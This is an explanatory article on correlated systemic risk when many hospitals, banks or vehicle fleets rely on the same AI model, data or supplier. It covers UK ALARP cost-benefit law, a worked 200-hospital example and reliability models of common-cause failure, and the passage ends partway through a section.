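# Correlated systemic risk from shared AI components in safety-critical sectors

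## What is shared, and how one fault reaches many sites

Correlated systemic risk from shared AI components is the risk that many organisations in one sector fail together because they rely on the same AI component. Hospitals use AI models to sort emergency patients by urgency, banks use them to spot fraud, and vehicle fleets use them to recognise pedestrians. Most of these organisations buy or download their models, often from the same few developers, and take on any defects the models have. A defect in a model used by two hundred hospitals can harm all of them, while a defect in software that one hospital built for itself would harm only that hospital.

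### Basic terms

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure or malfunction can harm their users, the public or the environment. Its examples include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators, chemical plant controls and emergency call lines. A safety-critical sector is a group of organisations that operate such systems. Banks fit the definition less well because the harm from their failures is mostly financial. However, *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, counts financial services alongside energy, water, transport, communications and healthcare because economic stability depends on them.

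A shared component is a model, dataset, software library, update channel or supplier service that many operators in a sector use. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) lists datasets, models, libraries and tests among the things that machine learning developers routinely reuse. Reuse makes sense because it spreads the cost of development, and an improvement to a common part helps everyone who uses it. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan called it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues extend the term to systems that only have parts in common.

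Engineers distinguish a failure, in which a system departs from its specified or expected behaviour, from a fault, the defect that causes it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) place a step between the two. The fault produces an error, which is a wrong value inside the system, and a safeguard may still catch the error before it leads to a failure. A fault can therefore exist for years without causing a failure. Suppose a triage model has never learned to recognise sepsis in patients whose heart drugs hold their pulse down. That fault is present from the day of installation but causes no failure until such a patient arrives.

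Shared software caused joint failures long before AI, but AI adds opacity, meaning that nobody can understand a component's inner workings well enough to predict when it will fail. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, developers arrive at the behaviour of a machine-learned system by experiment, from a large but limited set of examples, so there is no design to check for mistakes. For conventional computer control of dangerous machinery, engineers typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands and rely on near-complete understanding of the system to justify the claim that they have achieved it. If 200 hospitals buy the same triage model, none of them has that understanding.

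Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. If two models each get 5 per cent of cases wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25 per cent of cases (0.05 × 0.05). Bommasani and colleagues measure the excess by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the product of the separate failure rates. The result is 1 when there is no excess, and would be 8 if these two models were both wrong on 2 per cent of cases.

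### Systematic and systemic risk

Systematic risk, often confused with systemic risk, is the part of risk common to all members of a group, and it does not average out as the group grows. Take an invented sector of 200 hospitals, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a serious triage failure. If the failures are independent, two hospitals fail in an average year, and more than ten fail less than once in 100,000 years. If the risk comes entirely from one shared fault, no hospital fails in 99 years out of 100, and all 200 fail in the remaining year. Both cases average two failures a year, so the average cannot show whether a fault is shared. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures combine, relies on the same mathematical fact that expected losses add up whether or not the losses are independent.

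Systemic risk is the risk that a whole sector stops working. A triage model that is slightly too cautious wastes some nursing time each week at every hospital that uses it. That fault is systematic but not systemic, because no emergency department closes. If a single clearing bank's unshared software breaks down, it can halt payments for everybody, which is systemic but not systematic. A failure is both when all 200 hospitals lose their triage on the same morning and none has a working neighbour to take its patients.

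"Systemic" has other meanings in writing about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" for those that come from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI, including lost jobs and weakened human autonomy. The EU's AI Act applies the word to risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Bommasani and colleagues use "systemic failure" for something that happens to one person, such as a job applicant being rejected by every employer's software. None of these meanings requires a sector to stop working.

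### The layers that operators share

An AI product is the top of a stack, and a fault can enter at any level of it.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. If two hospitals run the same weights, an input that misleads one copy of the model is likely to mislead the other. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) notes that nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them for anyone to download, but that open release also lets more people look for faults.

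Many products use a fine-tuned foundation model, which is a large general model trained further on data from a specific task. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised the possibility that a shared base model would cause the same failures in every version adapted from it. Experiments have supported this only in part. When Bommasani and colleagues adapted one vision model and one language model to several tasks, sharing a base did not always make failures coincide more. The method of adaptation mattered a good deal. Training only a thin layer on top of the frozen base led to more shared failures than fine-tuning did.

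Shared training data had a more consistent effect. On three datasets used in fairness research, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. A gap in a popular dataset carries over to every model trained on it. An attacker who plants corrupted examples in such a dataset can also create a hidden weakness in many products. Thapa and colleagues point out that a model with this weakness may pass ordinary checks if they never include the input that triggers it.

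A shared test lets the same fault through at every site that relies on it, even though it doesn't cause the fault. If every vendor tests its triage model on the same public collection of cases, and that collection includes no patients on heart drugs, every model can pass while mishandling those patients, and every hospital using one will be falsely reassured.

Developers build and run neural networks with software libraries such as PyTorch. A bug or security hole in a library can affect products with unrelated models and data. An operator that deliberately buys two different models may still run both on the same library.

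The update channel, through which a supplier delivers new versions, determines how quickly a new fault reaches every customer. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes an insurer whose pricing and reserves both shift when the provider updates the underlying model. Providers can also change settings, such as the amount of computation behind each answer, without changing the version that customers see. Repairs arrive through the same channel, which is a benefit of sharing, but even a correct repair can move a market. If a new version raises the estimated flood risk in one region, for example, several insurers may cut their cover there at the same time.

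Finally, many operators have no copy of the model and use it through a cloud service. When the service stops, every customer loses access, even if the model has no defect. Insurers that use it to read claim documents would then all pay claims late at the same time. Cloud computing is itself concentrated, with three companies controlling 67 per cent of the market, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

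### One model under several brands

Buying from two vendors may not remove these dependencies, because many vendors of AI products do not make the underlying model. For example, one company may sell a triage tool that sends each patient's notes to a large developer's model, along with the company's own instructions, and displays the answer in its own interface. A rival may use the same model with different instructions and a different interface. Alternatively, both companies may download the same published weights and fine-tune them. In either case, a hospital that buys both tools still depends on a single underlying model.

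*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* explains that a fallback from another vendor may have the same defect that made the fallback necessary, and that switching vendors does not help if both services are built on the same base. An insurer can find this out only by tracing each application to its pretrained parts, which is hard to do from outside. Thapa and colleagues judge that the tools for producing an AI "bill of materials", a parts list for an AI product, are immature. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of company annual reports, found that only 29.2 per cent of the reports that mentioned AI named a vendor. Even a firm that knows its own suppliers does not know its competitors'. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), on the regulation of financial firms, describes the result as a dependency that no single firm can see from its own position or remove through its own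 controls.

Two products built on the same model need not fail alike. Their instructions, fine-tuning and customers differ, and the same error can matter a great deal to one insurer and hardly at all to another whose portfolio contains few of the affected buildings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways, so models that different companies built from scratch may also share weaknesses. A list of each product's components is therefore evidence about joint failure, but it can overstate or understate the risk.

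### Scattered, simultaneous and spreading failures

Sites can fail together in three ways, and the sums come out differently for each.

In a scattered failure, every site has the same fault, but a different event triggers it at each one. For example, all 200 hospitals use the triage model that misses sepsis in patients on heart drugs. One hospital sees such a patient in March, another in June, and a third sees none that year. Each case looks like a local mishap, and only someone who collects cases from different hospitals can see the pattern.

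In a simultaneous failure, one event affects every site at once. If the supplier sends out a bad update overnight, triage is wrong in all 200 hospitals by morning. A cloud outage works the same way, as does anything that stops a fleet of robotaxis across a city within minutes.

In a spreading failure, trouble at one site causes trouble at the next. For example, if one hospital loses its triage system and diverts its ambulances, the neighbouring hospital may fill up and have to divert its own, even if it uses a different model or none. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI, compares this kind of loss to a conflagration because the failure of one AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) spreads to others and may jump from one organisation to the next.

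Scattered and simultaneous failures are both common-cause failures, in which several systems fail because of one shared fault or event. In a spreading failure, or cascade, one failure causes the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats separating the two as a requirement for any assessment of combined harm, and an experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows that researchers can do this in practice. Pairs of AI agents worked in two arrangements. In one, the first agent handed its output to the second, so a bad handoff could explain why both failed. In the other, both agents received the task independently and neither saw the other's work. Their failures still coincided strongly, which spreading cannot explain.

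In the experiment's main comparison, failures were most weakly linked between agents from different vendors working in parallel, but the odds that one agent failed were still about 18 times higher when the other had failed. They were most strongly linked between two copies of one model in a handoff, where the odds were about 784 times higher. These two pairs differ in both vendor and arrangement, so the gap between the figures does not measure the effect of either alone. Some of the link between vendors may also come from the tasks, since two unrelated agents would both fail a very hard one.

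There is much less evidence on cascades that run through AI systems. Thapa and colleagues sorted sources by theme and found 157 on new abilities to attack or defend, but only 23 on failures that cross from one system to another. They attribute the shortage to the difficulty of observing such events.

Each type of failure calls for a different calculation. For scattered failures, an analyst estimates the year's total, and the first few cases can warn the remaining hospitals if anyone reports them. A simultaneous failure gives no such warning, and its size depends on how many sites the triggering event reaches. To estimate the size of a spreading failure, an analyst needs to know which sites depend on which others and how much spare capacity each has. Real events can combine these types. For example, if an update disables 150 hospitals, their ambulances go to the other 50.

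### How official bodies came to name the problem

When considering AI, financial regulators could draw on their existing concern about banks' dependence on a few cloud providers. According to *The AI Resilience Gap*, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified concentration among suppliers of AI models and infrastructure as a way AI could threaten the whole financial system.

The broader statements come from a series of international scientific reports that governments started at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, included a section on "market concentration risks and single points of failure". It argued that a flaw in a dominant model could cause simultaneous failures across finance, cybersecurity and defence. It gave two hypothetical examples. In one,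 several banks follow the same model and make similar decisions. In the other, an attack overloads a widely used AI service and disrupts the public infrastructure behind it.

The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, kept the section and added healthcare to the sectors at risk. It defined a single point of failure as a part whose failure disrupts the whole system. It also said there were no established methods for modeling the effects of such a failure in AI.

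The *International AI Safety Report 2026* no longer has a section on single points of failure. Its part on systemic risks covers labour markets and human autonomy, and single points of failure appear in the risk management chapter, among the institutional challenges for policymakers. The report still states, as strongly as before, that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that a fault in one of them can "propagate" across all the applications that depend on it. "Propagate" is an unfortunate word because it suggests a cascade. Every hospital that runs a shared model already has the model's faults, so a fault doesn't need to spread from one hospital to the next.

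## Why a cost-benefit test can pass at every site and fail for the sector

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires all employers in Great Britain, including hospitals, to protect staff and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means weighing each further safety measure against its cost. Engineers usually call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which enforces the duty at nuclear sites, publishes some of the fullest guidance on it.

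### The duty and its boundary

The usual test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. An employer may leave out a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a measure is still compulsory when the sacrifice only slightly outweighs the risk.

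No court has decided how far a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit to be "grossly" disproportionate. According to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), suggested factors at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public and about ten for higher ones. Under these factors, if a measure prevents £100,000 of expected public harm a year, an operator would have to spend up to £200,000 a year on it where the risk is low and up to £1 million where it is high. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) takes ten as the starting point for high risks but offers no formula. ONR's inspectors mostly judge disproportion qualitatively, and an operator cannot rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone.

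The government asked the economist John Fingleton to review nuclear regulation, and his *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) challenged the word "gross" in "gross disproportion". The review found the case law inconsistent and the UK out of line with other countries. It cited Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, who had called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". The remark comes from *Quantum v Baker*, as the law firm Burges Salmon points out, and lawyers disagree about whether it is binding. Fingleton proposed a test of plain proportionality that would consider how many people a failure might harm and whether a safety measure would prevent a desirable activity. He also wanted operators to use cost-benefit analysis more.

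The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which is more cautious than abolishing it. Progress has been slow. A government panel on tolerable nuclear risk was due to report by June 2026, but ONR (2026) was still waiting for its findings in late July. At the end of September, Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that some clarifications of risk definitions were over 90 days late. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reforms downplay safety risks.

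For shared components, the boundary of the test matters at least as much as the word "gross". ONR advises that risks and sacrifices outside an employer's undertaking are "not valid in the ALARP balance". Neighbouring sites should consider the dangers they pose to each other, but they can make a combined case about shared costs only if they belong to the same legal entity. Under that rule, 200 separately owned hospitals would make 200 separate assessments. The Fingleton review found that nobody has a duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable across the whole nuclear sector. The review was concerned with one operator's actions affecting another, such as late safety work at a dockyard affecting operations at sea, but the same gap can leave a fault in a shared component unaddressed.

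### The 200-hospital example

Suppose that each of 200 hospitals saves £300,000 a year by using the same AI triage model. Each year, each hospital has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault of its own, such as a bad connection to its patient records, and there is a 1 in 500 chance of a common fault that disables triage at all 200 hospitals at once. A hospital that fails alone loses only £20 million, because its neighbours can take its patients. If all the hospitals fail together, no neighbour can help, and each loses £200 million.

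An assessor at one hospital who costs every failure as an isolated one will calculate:

(1/1,000 + 1/500) × £20 million = £60,000 a year

The model's benefit is five times that, so it passes easily. The other 199 assessors do the same sum and get the same answer. If they cost the common fault at £200 million, the result is different:

(1/1,000 × £20 million) + (1/500 × £200 million) = £420,000 a year

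The model now costs each hospital £120,000 a year more than it saves. Across the sector, it saves £60 million a year but causes an expected loss of £84 million a year. Nearly all of that loss comes from a single £40 billion event with a 1 in 500 chance of happening in any year.

A careful assessor could still make this mistake. The hospital's own records may contain only isolated failures, and the supplier may not say who else uses the model. The assessor may also follow the guidance and leave out harm at other hospitals.

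If *p* is the yearly probability of the common fault, the model breaks even when £20,000 + (£200 million × *p*) = £300,000. This gives *p* = 0.0014, or about once in 700 years. The assumed probability of 0.002 is higher.

Under the legal test, going without the model is the safety measure, and the lost £300,000 is the sacrifice. (ONR accepts lost profit as part of the sacrifice.) The disproportion factor then lowers the break-even point:

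| Disproportion factor | Largest expected loss at which a hospital may keep the model | Break-even probability of the common fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £300,000 a year | 0.0014 (about 1 in 700) |
| 2 | £150,000 a year | 0.00065 (about 1 in 1,500) |
| 3 | £100,000 a year | 0.0004 (1 in 2,500) |
| 10 | £30,000 a year | 0.00005 (1 in 20,000) |

With a factor of ten, the hospitals would have to reject the model even on the mistaken figure of £60,000. A large factor can therefore make up for a joint loss the assessor overlooked, but only by luck. If Parliament reduced the factor to one and operators relied more on cost-benefit analysis, as Fingleton recommends, there would be less margin for this mistake.

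### What correlation changes

Correlation alone does not change the expected loss. If a joint failure cost each hospital £20 million, the same as an isolated one, each hospital's expected loss would be £60,000 a year whether the hospitals failed together or separately. The test gives the wrong answer in the example because a joint failure costs each hospital ten times as much as an isolated one. With a 1 in 500 chance of the common fault each year, the model breaks even when a joint failure costs £140 million per hospital, seven times the cost of an isolated one.

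Joint failures do more harm than the same failures would do separately when sites depend on the same reserves. A region may have enough spare beds, agency nurses and supplier engineers to rescue three hospitals at once but not 200. The extra harm depends on how many sites fail and for how long. Some joint failures cause no extra harm. If software that drafts routine appointment letters stopped at all 200 hospitals for a day, the total harm would be roughly 200 times the harm at one.

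A joint failure can harm an operator less than an isolated one while harming the public more. A bank whose payments stop may lose customers to its rivals, but if every bank's payments stop, customers have no working bank to switch to. Each bank therefore has less reason to guard against the joint failure, even though it would hurt customers more.

Even when sites that fail together lose no more in total than they would by failing separately, a site-by-site cost-benefit test can mislead if society is averse to catastrophe, if others bear the losses, or if nobody knows the probability of a joint failure.

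### Aversion to catastrophe

If a joint failure costs each of 200 hospitals £20 million, the sector has a 1 in 500 chance each year of losing £4 billion, which is an average loss of £8 million a year. Whether society should pay more than £8 million a year to avoid that risk depends on who bears the loss.

Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind (1970), in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions*, argued that a government that spreads a loss over enough people should generally ignore the uncertainty and use the average loss. A cautious person will pay a premium, above the average loss, to be rid of a risk. For small risks, the premium grows with the square of the stake, so halving the stake cuts the premium to a quarter. If *n* people share a loss equally, each person's premium is proportional to 1/*n*², and the total is proportional to 1/*n*. Among 40 million taxpayers, a £4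 billion loss is £100 each, and the total premium is negligible.

The argument assumes that the loss is spread and is unrelated to people's other income. A hospital failure can break both assumptions. Taxpayers can share the cost of compensation for a death, but not the death itself. A long failure of the payment system could also cost people their wages just as their taxes rise to pay for it. Arrow and Lind confined their result to costs that the government takes on, and accepted that risk aversion matters where individuals bear the loss. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, which economists often assume, the harm from losing a thirtieth of one's income is about 3 per cent greater than the money lost, and the harm from losing half is twice the money lost.

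Safety regulators already give large accidents some separate attention. ONR has a target for nuclear accidents that could kill 100 or more people, in addition to its limits on the risk to any one person. Limits on individual risk don't distinguish between deaths spread over many years and deaths concentrated in one year by a shared fault. Suppose a model serves 20 million patients and gives each a 1 in 2 million chance a year of dying because of a fault. That averages ten deaths a year, whether there are about ten separate deaths every year or 5,000 deaths in one year out of 500. In both cases, each patient's risk is half the one in a million that HSE guidance treats as broadly acceptable for the public. Fingleton recommended that nuclear regulators normally treat risks below that level as already low enough. If health regulators adopted the same rule, they would need an exception for shared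 faults. A 100-death target would help only if someone counted deaths across all the hospitals using the model.

Some people dispute that clustered deaths should count for more. Dying in the same week as others does not make a death worse for the person who dies, and a regulator that pays extra to prevent clusters may save fewer lives overall. One reason to fear clusters is that they overwhelm emergency services, but the £200 million figure already includes that cost. An analyst who also adds a weight for catastrophe could count that harm twice.

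### Costs that fall on others

In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied precautions whose value depends on what others do. Their leading example was airline baggage. An airline can screen every bag it checks in and still lose an aircraft to a bag from a less careful airline, as happened in 1988 when a bomb in a transferred suitcase destroyed Pan Am flight 103. Each airline therefore gains less from paying for screening when fewer other airlines screen.

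The same reasoning applies to a hospital deciding whether to keep a trained team that can do triage without AI. Suppose that over a ten-year contract the team would cost £1.8 million and would remove a 10 per cent chance of a £20 million failure. If the neighbouring hospitals all have such teams, this one saves an expected £2 million, so it keeps its team. If none of them do, assume there is a 25 per cent chance that their failures will flood this hospital with patients and cause the £20 million loss anyway. The team then helps in only 75 per cent of cases, and the expected saving falls to £1.5 million. That is less than the team costs, so the hospital does not keep it.

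Kunreuther and Heal's model therefore has two stable outcomes. In one, every hospital has a team and spends £1.8 million on it. In the other, no hospital has a team and each expects to lose £6.5 million, but none can do better by acting alone. In general, a team is worth paying for if it costs less than *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, where *p* is the chance of the hospital's own failure, *q* is the chance of being overwhelmed by others and *L* is the loss. With these figures, a hospital will pay once *q* falls below 10 per cent. A regulator or insurer that persuaded enough hospitals to reach that point could expect the rest to follow, which Kunreuther and Heal call tipping.

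If an AI model shared by neighbouring hospitals failed at all of them at once, a hospital that had kept a different model could take in their patients. It would pay the whole cost of using a different model, but much of the benefit would go to those patients and to the hospitals that could not treat them. A cost-benefit test limited to the hospital's own operations leaves out that benefit.

Other pressures push operators towards the same choice. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer's *Too Many to Fail* (2007) argues that governments find it harder to let many banks fail than one, which gives banks a reason to take the same risks. Safety law may have a similar effect through "relevant good practice", the established precautions that regulators normally accept as sufficient. If buying the most popular triage model became good practice, a hospital that chose another would have to do more to justify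 its choice, though ONR warns that good practice is only a starting point in novel situations.

Fingleton proposed a "controlling mind" for the nuclear sector to oversee the risks of many operators together. By the end of 2027, the UK government plans to give that role to the Ministry of Defence for defence sites and to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority for civil sites being dismantled. Each already has authority over a whole programme. Independent banks and vehicle operators have no equivalent body, so a regulator would have to take on the role. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can already consider effects on other operators' sites in its own enforcement decisions, although each operator's legal case must exclude them.

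### Unknown probabilities

In the hospital example, the decision depends on whether the annual probability of the common fault is above or below 0.0014. No hospital could measure a probability that small from a few years of use, and testing an opaque component also has limits, so an assessor may have only a range of guesses.

Expected loss depends on the average of those guesses, weighted by how plausible each is, and this average can be far from the best guess. Suppose an expert is 90 per cent confident that the common fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 1 in 50. The best guess is about one-fourteenth of the break-even point. The average, about 0.0021, is above the break-even point, so the model fails the test because of a possibility the expert considers unlikely.

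Martin Weitzman took this argument much further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). When people estimate a risk from limited data, they remain unsure how widely outcomes can vary. That uncertainty produces a "fat tail", in which the probability of extreme losses falls only slowly as the losses grow. If a loss ten times as large is always one-fifth as likely, each tenfold step adds twice as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman also assumed that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as society becomes poorer. Under these assumptions, society should be willing to give up almost everything to reduce the risk, a result Weitzman called the "dismal theorem". An analyst can get a finite answer by capping the worst loss, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

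William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem requires special assumptions about the tail of the probability distribution and people's aversion to extreme poverty. Taken literally, it would justify unlimited spending to remove a tiny chance of human extinction, and nobody behaves that way. Nordhaus added that societies can learn and change course before the worst happens.

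For a shared triage model, Nordhaus is right about the theorem itself, because the loss is large but finite and hospitals can stop using the model. Learning as they go is less reliable, because a simultaneous failure comes without warning. The modest practical lesson from Weitzman is that an assessor should average over the plausible probabilities rather than use only the most likely one.

### When sharing is the better choice

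Sharing a model can still be reasonable despite these risks, because the alternatives also fail. A developer that serves 200 hospitals can learn from cases that any one hospital hardly ever sees. If each hospital treats two patients a year whose heart drugs mask their sepsis, a local team would need 50 years to collect 100 examples. The shared developer could collect 400 in one year. A better model also prevents ordinary errors every day, and that benefit counts against the risk of a rare disaster.

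Hospitals that share a model can also pool money for better testing. If each contributed £10,000 a year, the sector could spend £2 million a year on testing that one model. This would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of the common fault from 0.002 to 0.00195, a reduction of only 2.5 per cent. No single hospital would spend £2 million for its own £10,000 share of the benefit, so the hospitals would need a way to pay jointly.

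Finally, one repair can fix every site. After a scattered failure, the supplier can correct the model everywhere before most hospitals see a patient who would trigger the fault. Quickly restoring the previous version can also shorten the outage when sites fail simultaneously. If the shorter outage cut the joint cost from £200 million to £130 million per hospital, the expected loss would fall to £280,000 a year, and the model would pass the cost-benefit test even though it failed just as often. The nuclear industry values repetition for similar reasons. ONR allows a completed plant to serve as the template for the next without reopening every safety argument, provided the operator takes account of experience and of differences between sites.

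Whether a shared model is better than separate ones depends on how often the separate ones would fail. Suppose that better testing reduces the chance of the common fault from 1 in 500 a year to 1 in 1,000. The shared model then has an expected loss of £220,000 per hospital, which is below its £300,000 benefit. If 200 locally built models brought the same benefit and failed independently, the shared model would be better only if each local one failed more often than about once in 90 years. A model built by a small hospital with no specialist staff seems likely to fail more often than that. If the local models had weaknesses in common, they would sometimes fail together, which would strengthen the case for sharing. At the original 1 in 500, the shared model would still be better than local ones that failed more than about once in 48 years, but the hospitals would do better with no AI triage.

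## How to calculate the chance that many systems fail together

The hospital example assumed a 1 in 500 chance each year that a common fault disables triage everywhere. Real operators rarely have such a figure. They may know how often one system fails, and they may have some evidence of how often two fail at once. Engineers, insurers and economists have built several models that use those figures to estimate the risk for a whole group of systems.

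### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Multiplying two failure rates gives the chance of a joint failure only if the failures are independent. Designers of flight control software once hoped to come close to independence by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why the versions would tend to fail together even if the teams never spoke to each other.

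Their model starts with the difficulty of an input, written θ. This is the share of all the programs that teams might write for the job that would get that input wrong. Take one input and pick two programs at random. Each has a chance θ of failing and the teams worked separately, so the chance that both fail is θ². To find the chance of a joint failure in use, average θ² over all the inputs the system will meet, giving common inputs more weight. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so:

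chance that both fail = (mean failure rate)² + variance of difficulty

Assuming that systems fail independently ignores the variance in their chance of failure from case to case. Suppose that 1 per cent of patients are hard cases, whose symptoms any triage model has a 10 per cent chance of misreading, and that no model misreads the other 99 per cent. Each model then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of patients, or 1 in 1,000. If two separately built models err independently on the hard cases, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of patients, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give 1 in a million, so joint failure is 100 times as likely as that calculation suggests. When one model fails, the patient must be a hard case, so the other model's chance of failing is 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

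Failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult. The same failure rate can go with very different chances of joint failure:

| Hard patients | Chance of misreading a hard patient | One model fails | Two models fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 per cent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
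| 0.1 per cent | 100 per cent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the bottom row, a second model adds no more than a second copy of the first would.

Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. This ratio would be 100 for the two models in the third row, although they share no data, code or supplier. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence of a shared component unless the researcher has allowed for some cases being harder than others.

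Voting among more versions helps, but less than it would if the versions failed independently. In one hypothetical case, Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000 and that no program failed on about 99 per cent of inputs. A majority vote needed 17 versions to fail on fewer than one input in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if failures were independent. Voting makes failure more likely on an input that more than half of all programs get wrong. If 60 per cent of programs fail on an input, a majority vote of three fails 65 per cent of the time and a vote of five fails 68 per cent of the time.

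The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might have written, but an operator has one particular pair, whose two programs might fail on entirely different inputs or on exactly the same ones. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), reports that multi-version systems were more reliable on average than single versions in every controlled experiment the reviewers knew of. In the best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, some sets of three voting programs still did worse than some single programs.

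### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in broadly the same way and so find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams must use different methods. Each input then has two difficulties, one for method A and one for method B, and the variance gives way to a covariance, which measures how far the two difficulties rise and fall together:

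chance that both fail = (mean failure rate of A × mean failure rate of B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Covariance can be negative, so two models can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose model A reads doctors' notes and model B reads heart rate and blood pressure. For each model, 1 per cent of patients are hard, and it misreads 10 per cent of those. If no patient is hard for both models, they never fail together. If a tenth of A's hard patients are also hard for B, both fail on 1 patient in 100,000, which is ten times the rate for independent failures but a tenth of the rate for two models built by the same method. The rate matches independence when 1 per cent of A's hard patients are also hard for B, which is the overlap expected by chance.

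*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) extended the result to hardware and argued that, other things being equal, two different methods do better than one method used twice. That condition may not hold. For example, if B misread half of A's hard patients, the pair would fail together on 1 patient in 2,000, and the hospital would do better with two models of type A.

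Designers of automated vehicles use the same reasoning when they measure distance with both a camera and a laser scanner. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) concludes from earlier software experiments that a diverse pair typically fails ten to a hundred times less often than a single version. It advises developers not to assume that the two versions fail independently. Bloomfield and colleagues also found that the overlap in failures may change over time. When they retrained a neural network that detects cyberattacks, its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but of 170,603 test cases, it got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. Retraining a vehicle's camera system could similarly make it fail in situations where the laser scanner also fails, though they did not test this. After every update,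 engineers may therefore need to measure again how often the two systems fail together.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often estimate how frequently systems fail together without analyzing why. When several systems do the same job in parallel, such as two emergency cooling pumps, engineers call each one a channel. The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that have a common cause and disable the other channels too.

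Suppose two channels each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, β is 0.1, and the system fails only if both channels fail.

- Common cause: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001
- Both channels failing separately: (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.00000081
- Total: about 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The second channel would make the system a thousand times more reliable if the channels failed independently, but only about ten times more reliable with a β of 0.1. The gain cannot be much more than 1/β, however good the channels are. Littlewood cites data on redundant hardware that put β between 0.07 and 0.4, which would limit the gain from a second channel to a factor of between about 2.5 and 14. He also cites a calculation for a three-channel system that needs at least two working channels and may fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. Each channel could fail on 18 demands in 1,000 if failures were independent, but on only about 5 in 1,000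 with realistic common causes.

The method assumes β stays constant as the channels improve, and Littlewood doubts this. Testing may remove the faults found in only one channel and leave the common ones. In the two-channel example, suppose testing removes 90 per cent of the separate failures and none of the common ones. Each channel's failure rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00019, and an engineer who still uses a β of 0.1 would expect the system to fail on about 1 demand in 50,000. But β has risen to 0.53, and the system still fails on 1 demand in 10,000.

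In the 200-hospital example, each hospital has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of failing alone and a 1 in 500 chance of failing with the rest, so β is about 0.67. If β were 0.4 and the risk of failing alone stayed the same, the chance of the common fault would be about 1 in 1,500 a year and the expected loss would be about £153,000 per hospital. The model would then pass a plain cost-benefit test. But beta factors from pumps and valves are a poor guide for AI models, because physical parts of the same design differ slightly and wear out at different times, while copies of a model are identical.

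### From two systems to two hundred

Insurers usually describe dependence with the correlation coefficient, ρ, which is 0 for unrelated losses and 1 for losses that always rise and fall together. A correlation that seems negligible between two sites can account for most of the risk in a large group.

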